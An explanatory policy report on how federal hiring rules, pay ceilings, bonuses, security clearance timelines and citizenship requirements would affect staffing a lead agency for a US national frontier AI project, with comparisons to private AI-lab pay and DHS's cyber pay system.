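# Hiring, Pay and Security Clearances in Choosing a Lead Agency for a US National AI Effort

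## How the US government hires, pays and clears technical staff

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build. A national AI effort would move some of that work under federal direction. The government might train models in its own laboratories, run a joint project with the companies, or direct a programme that they carry out under contract. In each case, Congress or the president would have to name a lead agency, meaning the department, laboratory or office that runs the effort and hires its staff.

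The choice of lead agency strongly affects who can work on the project, because federal agencies hire under different rules. Title 5 of the US Code, the general civil service law, covers most civilian staff, but Congress has given many agencies their own exceptions and has also written exceptions for new missions. When it created NASA in 1958 to run the civilian space programme, it let the administrator appoint up to 260 scientists, engineers and managers outside the civil service rules. Agencies without an exception must recruit on the standard terms.

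No agency runs a national frontier AI project today. Even in defence and intelligence, policy favours buying AI systems over building them. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology to their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

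### The Super Intelligence Force

The nearest thing to a central office is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Donald Trump put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal civilian hiring and pay. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

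The Force has 120 days to analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The period began on 15 October, when the Force met and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and it ends in mid-February 2027. At that meeting, the members agreed to commission a risk study from the president's outside science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. Clayton said they had also set up protocols and committees, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

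Public evidence suggests that the Force has no staff or hiring powers of its own. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority, and federal powers to appoint people and set their pay rest largely on statute. The work has gone to officials who already hold other posts. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September, while Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

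The task force's later activity is also consistent with a coordinating committee. Its November meeting covered AI-powered cyberattacks and ways to let infrastructure operators describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The auditors will add to the number of people checking frontier models, but the companies rather than the government will hire them.

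The president could staff the Force without waiting for Congress. Under section 3161 of title 5, a temporary organisation created by executive order for a specific project may hire people outside the competitive service, borrow employees from other agencies and accept volunteers, for up to three years. The Department of Government Efficiency used this provision in 2025. However, basic pay for most staff of such an organisation is capped at the top of the ordinary federal scale, so the Force would still need an agency with better terms, or a new law, to recruit frontier researchers.

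### From job offer to first day

Suppose a senior researcher at a private AI laboratory, a US citizen with a doctorate and ten years' experience, wants to join an agency with no special exceptions. The agency first has to decide what kind of appointment to make.

Under the competitive service, the default for federal civilian jobs, the agency advertises the post, assesses applicants, sorts them into quality groups and gives preference to eligible veterans. The hiring manager then chooses from the resulting list. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) put the average time to hire at 101 days in fiscal year 2023, against a target of 80. A researcher with a competing offer from a company may well accept it in that time.

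Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring but does not raise salaries. Where OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, an agency can appoint any qualified applicant without the ranking and preference steps, but it must still give public notice of the job. In December 2023, OPM granted this authority across the government for AI work by computer scientists, computer engineers, IT specialists and program analysts at grades GS-9 to GS-15. The policy has survived the change of administration. Hinton (2025), in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, reminded agencies that governmentwide direct hire covers certain AI posts and that they must still check candidates' qualifications by appropriate methods.

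Agencies can also hire through the excepted service, which covers jobs that a statute, the president or OPM has exempted from the competitive hiring rules, including whole agencies such as the CIA and the FBI. An excepted agency can design its own selection process, and some also have their own pay systems. But "excepted" refers only to how employees are appointed, and many excepted employees are on the same pay scale as those in the competitive service.

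Most professional staff are paid on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. A new doctorate usually qualifies its holder for GS-11 or GS-12, while a senior researcher would expect GS-15. New employees normally start at step 1 of their grade, which for GS-15 pays about $169,000 in the Washington area in 2026. An agency can start someone at a higher step if they have superior qualifications or it has a special need for their skills. However, GS salaries, including the supplement for local labour markets, may not exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule (EX), the scale for top officials, which is $197,200 in 2026. A GS-15 employee reaches that cap about halfway up the grade in Washington, and within the first few steps in San Francisco, where much of the AI industry works, after which further steps bring no more money.

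An agency can pay somewhat more for a scientific or professional (ST) post, which is for research work above GS-15. OPM controls the number of these posts. Their salaries can reach level II of the Executive Schedule, $228,000 in 2026, if OPM has certified the agency's performance appraisal system.

Once the grade and salary are agreed, the agency makes a tentative offer. Ethics officials then review the researcher's finances. Shares in an AI company may create a conflict of interest that has to be resolved before certain work can begin. If the job involves classified information, investigators also examine the applicant's history for a security clearance, which can add months. During the wait, the researcher needs a reason to stay interested and a private employer willing to keep paying them. The agency makes a final offer and sets a start date only after these checks. New hires take an oath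 of office on their first day, and most newcomers to the competitive service also begin a one-year probation with few rights to appeal a dismissal.

### Bonuses and the ceiling on total pay

Federal managers can offer a recruitment bonus for a hard-to-fill post. The standard maximum is 25% of annual salary for each year the recruit agrees to serve, up to four years. OPM can approve 50% a year, but the total still cannot exceed one year's salary. An agency can also pay a retention bonus, normally up to 25% of salary, to an employee who would otherwise be likely to leave, but it cannot start one while the employee is still serving out a recruitment agreement.

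A separate rule limits what an employee can receive in a calendar year from salary, bonuses and awards combined. For GS staff the ceiling is level I of the Executive Schedule, $253,100 in 2026. If the senior researcher is paid at the GS cap, a 25% bonus adds $49,300 and brings the year's total to $246,500, just under the ceiling. A 50% bonus would bring the total to $295,800, which is $42,700 over it. The agency would pay the excess at the start of the next year, when it would count toward that year's ceiling. A larger bonus therefore mainly changes when the researcher is paid. Leaving aside annual raises, the most the researcher could earn this way over a four-year agreement is about $986,000, equal to five years' salary.

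The ST route is better because staff in a certified appraisal system have a higher ceiling on total pay, equal to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. An ST researcher on $228,000 with a 25% bonus would receive $285,000, which is roughly the best ordinary federal offer. Federal staff also get a pension, a matched savings plan and subsidised health insurance, which these ceilings do not count, and Hinton encouraged agencies to show candidates the whole package.

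According to Hinton's memo, agencies can use most of the flexibilities on their own authority, but they need OPM's approval for special rates (higher pay tables for occupations with shortages) and for critical position pay, which can raise pay for a small number of posts above the normal ceiling. Special rates stop at the same $197,200, so they do not help at the top of the scale. Kupor, who heads OPM, also helps set AI policy as a member of the Force. That could speed up individual requests, but OPM cannot waive a ceiling set by Congress.

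### What the frontier companies pay

Salary is the smaller part of private pay, and public data on it is reasonably good because companies that sponsor foreign workers must state the wage they offer in federal filings. Business Insider reviewed such filings from early 2025 and found an average salary of $292,115 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI, with a maximum of $530,000. For 14 technical employees at Anthropic, the average was $387,500 and the range was $300,000 to $690,000. These are small samples of one kind of hire, and they exclude stock and bonuses. Still, the best ordinary federal offer is close to the average OpenAI salary in these filings, so an agency that had to compete on salary alone would be behind, but not hopelessly.

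The main pay gap comes from stock, which no federal agency offers. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across a workforce of about 4,000. A few very large grants pull up the average, so it overstates what a typical engineer gets. The shares also vest over time, and employees of a private company can sell them only when the company allows it. But even a third of that average would exceed everything a GS-15 can earn in a year, including bonuses.

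A few AI researchers can command far higher pay than other technical staff. Meta was recruiting for a new AI laboratory in the summer of 2025, and the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down its offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. The second offer averages about $62 million a year, nearly 250 times the EX-I salary. Packages of this size are a poor guide to the cost of staffing a national project with several hundred engineers, but they matter if the project's success depends on a few particular people.

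| Position | Yearly salary | Yearly bonus or stock |
|---|---|---|
| GS-15 at the cap, 2026 | $197,200 | up to $49,300 in bonus |
| ST researcher at the cap, 2026 | $228,000 | up to $57,000 in bonus |
| OpenAI technical staff, 2025 | $292,115 (average of 29 filings) | about $1.5 million in stock (average of all employees) |
| Anthropic technical staff, 2025 | $387,500 (average of 14 filings) | stock in addition |
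| Deitke at Meta, 2025 offer | about $62 million a year, all forms of pay together | included at left |

The federal rows assume the standard 25% recruitment bonus.

### How much the money matters

There is decent evidence that pay is not all that matters in recruiting, at least among scientists. The economist Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), studied biologists with new doctorates or postdoctoral training who held several job offers at once. He compared the offers each person had received, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would have skewed a comparison between people. Jobs with room to do and publish science came with lower salaries, so employers could evidently pay less where they offered that freedom. The study concerns biologists a generation ago, and the salary differences were far smaller than a factor of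 five, so it is much better evidence for the direction of the effect in AI than for its size.

Recruiting within the AI industry partly fits this. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had declined a Meta package worth as much as $1.5 billion over several years. Meta disputed that description, and Tulloch joined the company two months later. Deitke, who had also refused at first, accepted when the offer doubled. People in this position can consider things other than pay, but most of them also hold stakes in the company they would be leaving, so a refusal doesn't prove that they are indifferent to money.

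Retention figures are a little more informative because they cover ordinary staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. All four companies pay very well, so the differences probably come from something other than the level of pay. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously is one plausible explanation, and the fast rise in the value of its shares is another. The figures can't be used to separate these explanations, and they compare rich employers with one another, so they are weak evidence that a researcher would give up most of their income for a mission.

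Computing power is a different sort of attraction because researchers need it to do their work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the recruits he met asked for few people to manage and as many AI chips as possible. The remark is plausible, although he was in the middle of a hiring campaign and had good reason to play down money. Researchers cannot train frontier models without a very large cluster, so their skills would lapse at an agency that lacked one.

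On these points, a national project might compete better than its pay scale suggests. It could offer a mission that no company can match and, with enough funding, it could offer the computing power too. Good colleagues would be harder to promise at the start, since the first recruits would have no one to join. Freedom to publish would be the hardest to offer if the work were classified. By Stern's reasoning, an employer that takes this freedom away should expect to pay more for the same scientist, but federal agencies would be paying less.

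Personal finances probably matter too. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can live on $285,000 and choose a few years of public service for the work itself. A younger engineer whose stock has not yet vested usually forfeits it on leaving. Standard federal terms should therefore work best for people late in a lucrative career and for those just starting out, who have little to give up. An agency would find it hardest to hire the engineers in between, who do much of the daily work of training and testing models, without an exception to the pay rules.

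## Security clearances and the citizenship requirement

A security clearance is a finding that a person may see classified information, at Secret or Top Secret level. Some intelligence material, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires further approval beyond Top Secret. A national AI effort would need cleared staff if it used intelligence or weapons data, or if the government classified the models and training methods themselves. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. Contractors' employees wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. A lead agency would therefore lose some recruits because they are ineligible and others because the process takes too long.

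### From sponsorship to access

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. An agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to sponsor them for a post that needs access. The company also needs a facility clearance. As part of that process, the Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks for foreign ownership or control, and it aims to finish the check within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases. A frontier AI company with large foreign shareholders might also have to limit their influence over the classified work, a step DCSA aims to complete in an average of 45 days.

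The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, police record and drug use. Agency officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that this usually takes 3 to 10 days and that corrections take another 2 to 5 (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). The whole package can be returned if fingerprints are missing or the form is incomplete. This happens in about 3% of cases and adds an average of 12.5 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

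Investigators next search police, court and credit records and confirm jobs and degrees. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. DCSA carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026). The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and some other agencies investigate some or all of their own people.

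A different official, the adjudicator, makes the decision. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the government-wide standard since 2017, adjudicators weigh 13 matters, including allegiance, foreign influence, debts, drugs and the handling of protected information. Few facts disqualify an applicant automatically. For example, someone who defaulted on a loan six years ago and has since repaid it will probably pass. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, while DCSA adjudicates cases for contractors' staff and most Defense Department personnel.

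Access to SCI also requires approval from an intelligence agency or an office acting for one. Some intelligence agencies require a polygraph test or a psychological evaluation as well. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, its whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average, and an existing clearance may not speed it up.

Elsewhere, people who already hold a clearance can usually move between agencies quickly. Government policy gives agencies five working days to decide whether to accept a clearance that another agency granted. DCSA takes up to two days for moves within the Defense Department, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council does not yet publish figures for moves between other departments. Automated checks of criminal,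 financial and other records continue for as long as someone holds a clearance.

### Why the published times disagree

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that in the last quarter of 2025 initial Top Secret clearances took 227 days and Secret clearances took 156. These DCSA figures were for contractors' employees and covered only the fastest 90% of cases. In 2026 DCSA began reporting the average of all cases instead, which ClearanceJobs later reported as 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret.

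The rise from 227 days for the fastest 90% of cases to 243 days for all cases doesn't show that Top Secret clearances slowed down. If the fastest 90% still averaged 227 days, the slowest tenth would have averaged 387 days, about 13 months, which is plausible for cases with complications. The same calculation for Secret clearances gives 566 days for the slowest tenth. That seems long for a simpler check, so Secret clearances may have slowed.

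The government-wide reports average military, civilian and contractor cases together. William Henderson, a former investigator, explained on ClearanceJobs that the large number of military recruits makes these averages quite different from the contractor figures. The contractor figures are probably the better guide for a senior AI researcher, whose case differs from that of a typical 19-year-old recruit.

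| Cases counted | Period | Average time for Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | January–March 2025 | 206 days |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 205 days |
| Government-wide, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 148 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 227 days |
| Contractors, all cases | latest figure, 2026 | 243 days |

The two government-wide figures for October 2025 onward also include some other high-risk posts.

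Older statistics are even less reliable. GAO checked 42 timeliness figures from mid-2024 and found 36 inaccurate, mostly because DCSA had miscalculated the averages for the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA should have dropped the slowest 10% of cases once and measured every phase on the rest, but it also dropped the slowest 10% within each phase, which made each phase look shorter than it was. For the General Services Administration, DCSA reported an average of 28 days for the opening phase when the correct figure was 36. The mistake affected figures for 95% of clearances from 2020 to 2024. DCSA corrected its method starting in October 2024, so part of the apparent slowdown around that time may come from the correction.

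### A smaller backlog and a slow decision

DCSA has made progress on its investigation backlog, which fell from 259,000 cases in September 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the end of June, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The council's supplemental tables list 152,000 for the same quarter. Follow-up work on alerts about people who already have clearances tripled to 27,000 cases in that period, which may explain much of the difference between the two totals.

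Investigations became faster as the backlog shrank. For the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, the category that includes Top Secret, the average fell from 157 days in mid-2025 to 67 a year later. Including the slowest 10%, the later average was 82 days.

For contractors, however, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Of the 243 days, the opening phase takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A faster investigation gets the file to the adjudicator sooner but doesn't shorten the adjudication itself.

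Adjudicating high-risk cases took only 40 days government-wide in the summer of 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that period. That figure leaves out the slowest cases and is a year older, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, the gap suggests that an agency with its own adjudicators and the freedom to put AI staff first could clear employees sooner than a company relying on DCSA could.

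Agencies that hire their own staff directly can also have a queue for clearances. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend government networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

DCSA is also using AI to speed up the checks. An official described software that makes many small decisions and passes the result to a person, and the agency said this cuts background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Some checks may now take hours, but the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days in the quarter when the official spoke.

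GAO's main concern in 2026 was the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system on which further improvement depends. The Defense Department began developing NBIS in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems it is meant to replace. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

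Czyz testified that the new cost estimate was reliable but the schedule was not, because the programme had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project or analysed its schedule risks. The target is now the end of fiscal year 2027. Delays to NBIS have also helped push back Trusted Workforce 2.0, the wider vetting reform that began in 2018, from 2026 to 2028. Czyz said processing averaged 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. An AI project that started in 2027 should therefore plan on roughly the current system.

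### Citizenship and the AI workforce

The civil service has its own citizenship rule, separate from the one for clearances. Executive Order 11935, which President Gerald Ford signed in 1976, limits competitive-service jobs to US citizens and nationals. An agency that can't find a qualified citizen may appoint a non-citizen, but only in the excepted service. Excepted agencies have more freedom to hire non-citizens, unless their own rules require citizenship.

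Even then, a clause that Congress renews in its annual spending laws stops agencies from paying most non-citizens for work in the continental United States. The clause exempts some groups, including permanent residents seeking citizenship. Neither restriction covers a contractor's employees. A company or university could therefore hire an Indian researcher on a work visa for unclassified research, even though the agency funding the research could not.

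The requirements for classified work are much stricter, whoever the employer is. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 restricts clearances to citizens, but an agency with a compelling reason can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only what the United States would release to their country of citizenship. Under the rules for contractors, a limited access authorization cannot go above Secret or cover intelligence information. Limited access could help a project use a British specialist, but it is practically useless for a Chinese citizen because the United States releases almost nothing classified to China.

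The number of people these rules exclude is uncertain because most sources count the foreign-born, many of whom have become citizens and can apply for a clearance. About 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) found that immigrants, particularly from Asian countries, play a central role in US frontier AI companies.

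Among the very top researchers, the share can be even higher. All 11 researchers Meta named when it unveiled its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Eleven hand-picked people are too few to represent the field, but a national project would want people like them.

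MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, used a different measure in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024), which traced where authors at a leading 2022 conference had taken their first degrees. Among the top-ranked researchers at US institutions, 38% had graduated in China and 37% in the United States. These figures measure education rather than birthplace or citizenship, although most people take a first degree in the country where they grew up.

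There is less data on citizenship itself. Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, which suggests that the rule excludes over half of new doctoral graduates. Visa counts are much less helpful. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 AI workers on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, in fiscal year 2024. That count relied on job titles and small AI-focused employers, and it leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas. The group also collected estimates of the whole AI workforce, but they range from about 40,000 to 285,000, so these numbers don't give a reliable non-citizen share.

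The share of researchers who are not citizens probably falls with age. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that top researchers of Chinese origin who were already in the United States have tended to stay. But people born in India and China often wait years for permanent residence first. The citizenship rule would therefore affect younger researchers most.

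### Foreign relatives and drug use

A naturalised citizen can apply for a clearance but may find it harder to get one. If a researcher became a US citizen in 2022 and has parents living in Shanghai, the adjudicator will ask how close the family is, what the parents do, whether the Chinese government could put pressure on the researcher through them, and how strong the researcher's ties to the United States are. None of these factors is an automatic bar, but they make the result hard to predict, and a researcher who already has a good job may decide not to apply.

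Drug use is a more avoidable problem. A federal statute forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. This includes recreational marijuana, even in California, because federal law governs. In 2021 guidance, the director of national intelligence told agencies to treat past marijuana use as relevant but not decisive, and to consider how often and how recently it happened. The Institute for Law & AI argued in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage useful people, especially in Silicon Valley. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers the standards affect. Some of the people they deter would probably qualify if they stopped using drugs and waited.

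### An illustration with 100 researchers

Suppose an agency makes tentative offers to 100 AI researchers for Top Secret posts, choosing them on skill alone. Suppose also that 40 are not citizens, and that six of the 60 citizens refuse vetting or have to rule themselves out. The other 54 citizens apply for clearances on the same day.

Assume also that 5% of cases finish within three months, 35% within six months and 85% within a year. These shares are invented, because DCSA does not publish the spread of times, but they fit the current average. If the four successive groups average 75, 140, 250 and 480 days, the overall mean is 243 days. For simplicity, assume that nobody fails or gives up and that SCI approval takes no extra time.

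On these assumptions, three of the 100 can start within three months, 19 within six months and 46 within a year. Shorter waits would make the early numbers much higher, but even instant clearance could add only eight people to the one-year total. The number of non-citizens affects that total more. If a tenth of the citizens again dropped out, 61 people could start within a year in a group with 20 non-citizens, compared with 31 in a group with 60.

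### The counterintelligence case for strict vetting

Foreign governments have good reason to want the work of a frontier AI project, and one employee may be able to give it to them. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on ordinary storage devices, and a thief who copies them gets the result of a training run that may have cost billions of dollars. Private companies have already suffered smaller thefts. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while pursuing business ventures in China.

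The concern about foreign relatives is also reasonable, because a foreign government can threaten the parents of even a loyal researcher. Investigators also often cannot check the years a researcher spent abroad. In most cases, for example, they cannot interview a former neighbour in Shanghai.

However, vetting misses some spies, and citizenship is a crude way to identify them. Theodore Hall, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, was born in New York. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he spied for Moscow. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the Manhattan Project team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A few cases aren't enough to determine how much espionage strict vetting prevents, particularly since the people it deters never appear in the record.

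Checks after hiring may let agencies rely less on the first investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting finds problems in high-risk posts three years earlier, on average, than the old periodic reviews did. Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. Most of these checks look for things like arrests and debts, so they would probably not have caught a careful spy such as Ames. Full vetting before access seems well justified for people who can copy model weights or change the security systems around them, but less so for people who test published models.

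### Ways to shorten the wait

Applied to the same 100 researchers, the possible remedies differ widely in how many people they bring in.

| Arrangement | At work within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the final clearance | 3 | 19 | 46 |
| Grant interim clearances to half of the applicants | 27 | 27 | 46 |
| Clear all willing citizens in advance | 54 | 54 | 54 |
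| Let applicants start on unclassified work | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Keep 80 posts unclassified and open to non-citizens | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An interim clearance gives an applicant temporary access after a favourable review of the questionnaire, fingerprints and first record checks. The government can withdraw it at once if the investigation finds a problem. The table assumes that half of the applicants get one within three months and that these are the people whose full cases would have finished first. Henderson pointed out that DCSA could publish the real share and the usual wait but does not. Interim access does not normally extend to SCI. It works best for a researcher with a simple history and no close family abroad, so it would do little for many naturalised citizens.

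Clearing people in advance removes almost all of the wait for them, but they need a sponsor. Contractors may not request clearances just to build a pool of cleared staff, and an agency can sponsor someone only for a role that requires access to classified information. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve of experts who would be vetted and cleared before a crisis, and joining it would give them such a role. Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force and also sets clearance policy as director of national intelligence, so the Force has an unusually direct route to such a change. But someone would still have to guess which researchers the project will need.

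An agency can avoid most of the guesswork by letting new staff begin on unclassified work after a preliminary determination, an early decision that someone is trustworthy enough to start while the full investigation continues. For high-risk posts, this early decision took 24 days on average in spring 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of vetted workers do not have to wait for a final decision. The estimate covers only the roughly half of agencies that responded and includes many low-risk jobs, so it may well be too high for AI posts.

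A preliminary determination does not give new staff access to classified files, so they would need useful unclassified work for perhaps eight months, such as writing training software or running experiments on open models. If adjudicators then refused someone a clearance, the agency would have to find that person permanent unclassified work or let them go.

Only the last arrangement in the table opens posts to non-citizens. If 80 of the 100 posts need no clearance, the 40 non-citizens and the six citizens who avoided vetting can fill some of them. The 20 researchers in classified posts can start on unclassified tasks. On the earlier assumptions, one of them would be cleared after three months, seven after six months and 17 after a year.

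Frontier companies already train leading models with international and mostly uncleared staff. But a federal agency would have trouble hiring non-citizens directly, so staffing the project this way favours a lead agency that works through contractors. Export rules would still apply, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has refugee status. A project that began in the open could also become classified later, as its models grew more dangerous or more useful to the military. The non-citizens would then lose access to work they had helped to build, and the project would have to replace them from the smaller pool of citizens.

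## Two attempts to raise the pay ceiling: Homeland Security's cyber service and critical position pay

A researcher who can get a clearance and is willing to wait for it still has to accept federal pay. Congress has given agencies several ways around the General Schedule cap of $197,200, and two of them have a long enough record to judge. A 1990 law lets any agency ask to pay more for a particular post, which is called critical position pay. A 2014 law let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) build a separate pay system for its cybersecurity staff. Both laws had been in place for years before many people benefited from them.

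### The cyber talent system

In December 2014, Congress let the secretary of homeland security hire and pay cybersecurity staff outside most civil service rules. The department took almost seven years to use this power. It published the rules for its Cybersecurity Talent Management System in August 2021 and opened the system that November. According to DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), the department received about $49 million to design the system between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, and about $13 million more in 2021 to finish the work.

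Under the General Schedule, an official grades each job by its duties, and whoever does the job earns a salary in that grade. DHS instead starts with the applicant, using standardised assessments of cybersecurity skills to help determine their work level and its salary range. It then sets a salary within that range based on the applicant's skills, their expected contribution and the department's priorities. It can disregard their previous pay. Later raises depend mainly on contribution, and nobody gets one for length of service alone. DHS can also add a supplement in expensive local markets and offer a signing bonus of up to 20% of salary.

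A system like this would suit AI research, where some of the best people are young and have unusual backgrounds. A 25-year-old engineer who left a doctoral program to train models at a frontier company might struggle to qualify for GS-15, but an agency that tested skill directly could place that engineer near the top of its scale.

The ordinary salary ceiling in the DHS system is the vice president's pay, about $292,000 in 2026. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, the secretary or a delegate can approve a higher salary for a named person, up to 150% of EX-I. That upper limit was $332,100 when FedScoop reported on the new rules in 2021, and it is now $379,650. Anyone earning more than the vice president must hold a renewable appointment, which ends on a set date unless DHS extends it, so the best-paid staff have less job security than their colleagues.

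The regulations don't limit how many people can earn these salaries, and DHS can approve them without asking OPM. However, the system covers only cybersecurity work. Protecting model weights or testing a model's hacking ability would probably count, but training a frontier model would be hard to justify as cybersecurity work.

### How many people DHS hired

DHS hoped to make 150 offers through the new system by the end of September 2022. It had made about four hires by late August, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022), and finished the fiscal year with 21. The total had reached about 80 in April 2023, when CISA director Jen Easterly testified to a House committee, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

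A decade after Congress passed the law, ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reported 345 offers and 189 employees. The difference may include people who declined, were still being vetted or had already left. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reported that the department's inspector general later found DHS had hired several hundred people through the system since 2021, compared with an estimate of 2,000.

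Much of the delay probably came from the new system itself rather than a lack of applicants. Easterly testified that CISA had hired 516 people in the previous year by all routes, so it could evidently recruit at a fair pace. Some of those jobs were not in cybersecurity, but DHS had expected the new system to suit nearly 1,000 of its 1,500 vacancies. Easterly called introducing the system across the department "a real project". Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, said DHS had taken too long to launch it. The first hire took six months.

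The inspector general attributed the department's wider trouble in hiring cybersecurity, IT and AI staff to inconsistent hiring practices across its component agencies, higher pay at private employers, and complex clearance requirements. The high salary ceiling could help only with the pay gap.

DHS received about $62 million to design the system before it opened. This cost was fixed, but so far it has been high, at roughly $330,000 for each of the 189 employees.

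DHS can't say how much difference the higher pay made. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) compared five civilian departments against 15 good practices in workforce planning. DHS fully followed 14, far more than any of the others, but it had not evaluated whether its remedies for recruitment and retention problems, including market-sensitive pay, worked. DHS staff also told GAO that limited budgets were making it harder to recruit and keep people.

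The system still exists. DHS's *Cybersecurity Specialist Job*, a notice online in May 2026, advertised entry-level jobs at CISA, the Secret Service, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and other parts of the department, apparently under the same system. CISA is one of the system's main users, but it was still rebuilding in June 2026 after losing about a third of its workforce, according to Bhakta (2026) in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. A special salary is less attractive at an agency that has recently lost so many people.

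### Critical position pay and its limits

Critical position pay, under section 5377 of title 5, raises the salary for one existing post at a time, without requiring a new pay system. OPM grants permission after consulting the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

To meet the legal test, a post must require exceptionally deep expertise in a technical, scientific, professional or administrative field and be critical to an important part of the agency's mission. The agency may then raise pay only as much as is necessary to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. A leading specialist in training large models should qualify easily, but good software engineers might not, even if the project needed a hundred of them.

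Congress also limited the number of such posts to 800 at a time across all agencies. At most 30 of those can be jobs that would otherwise be on the Executive Schedule, such as agency head. OPM cannot raise either limit.

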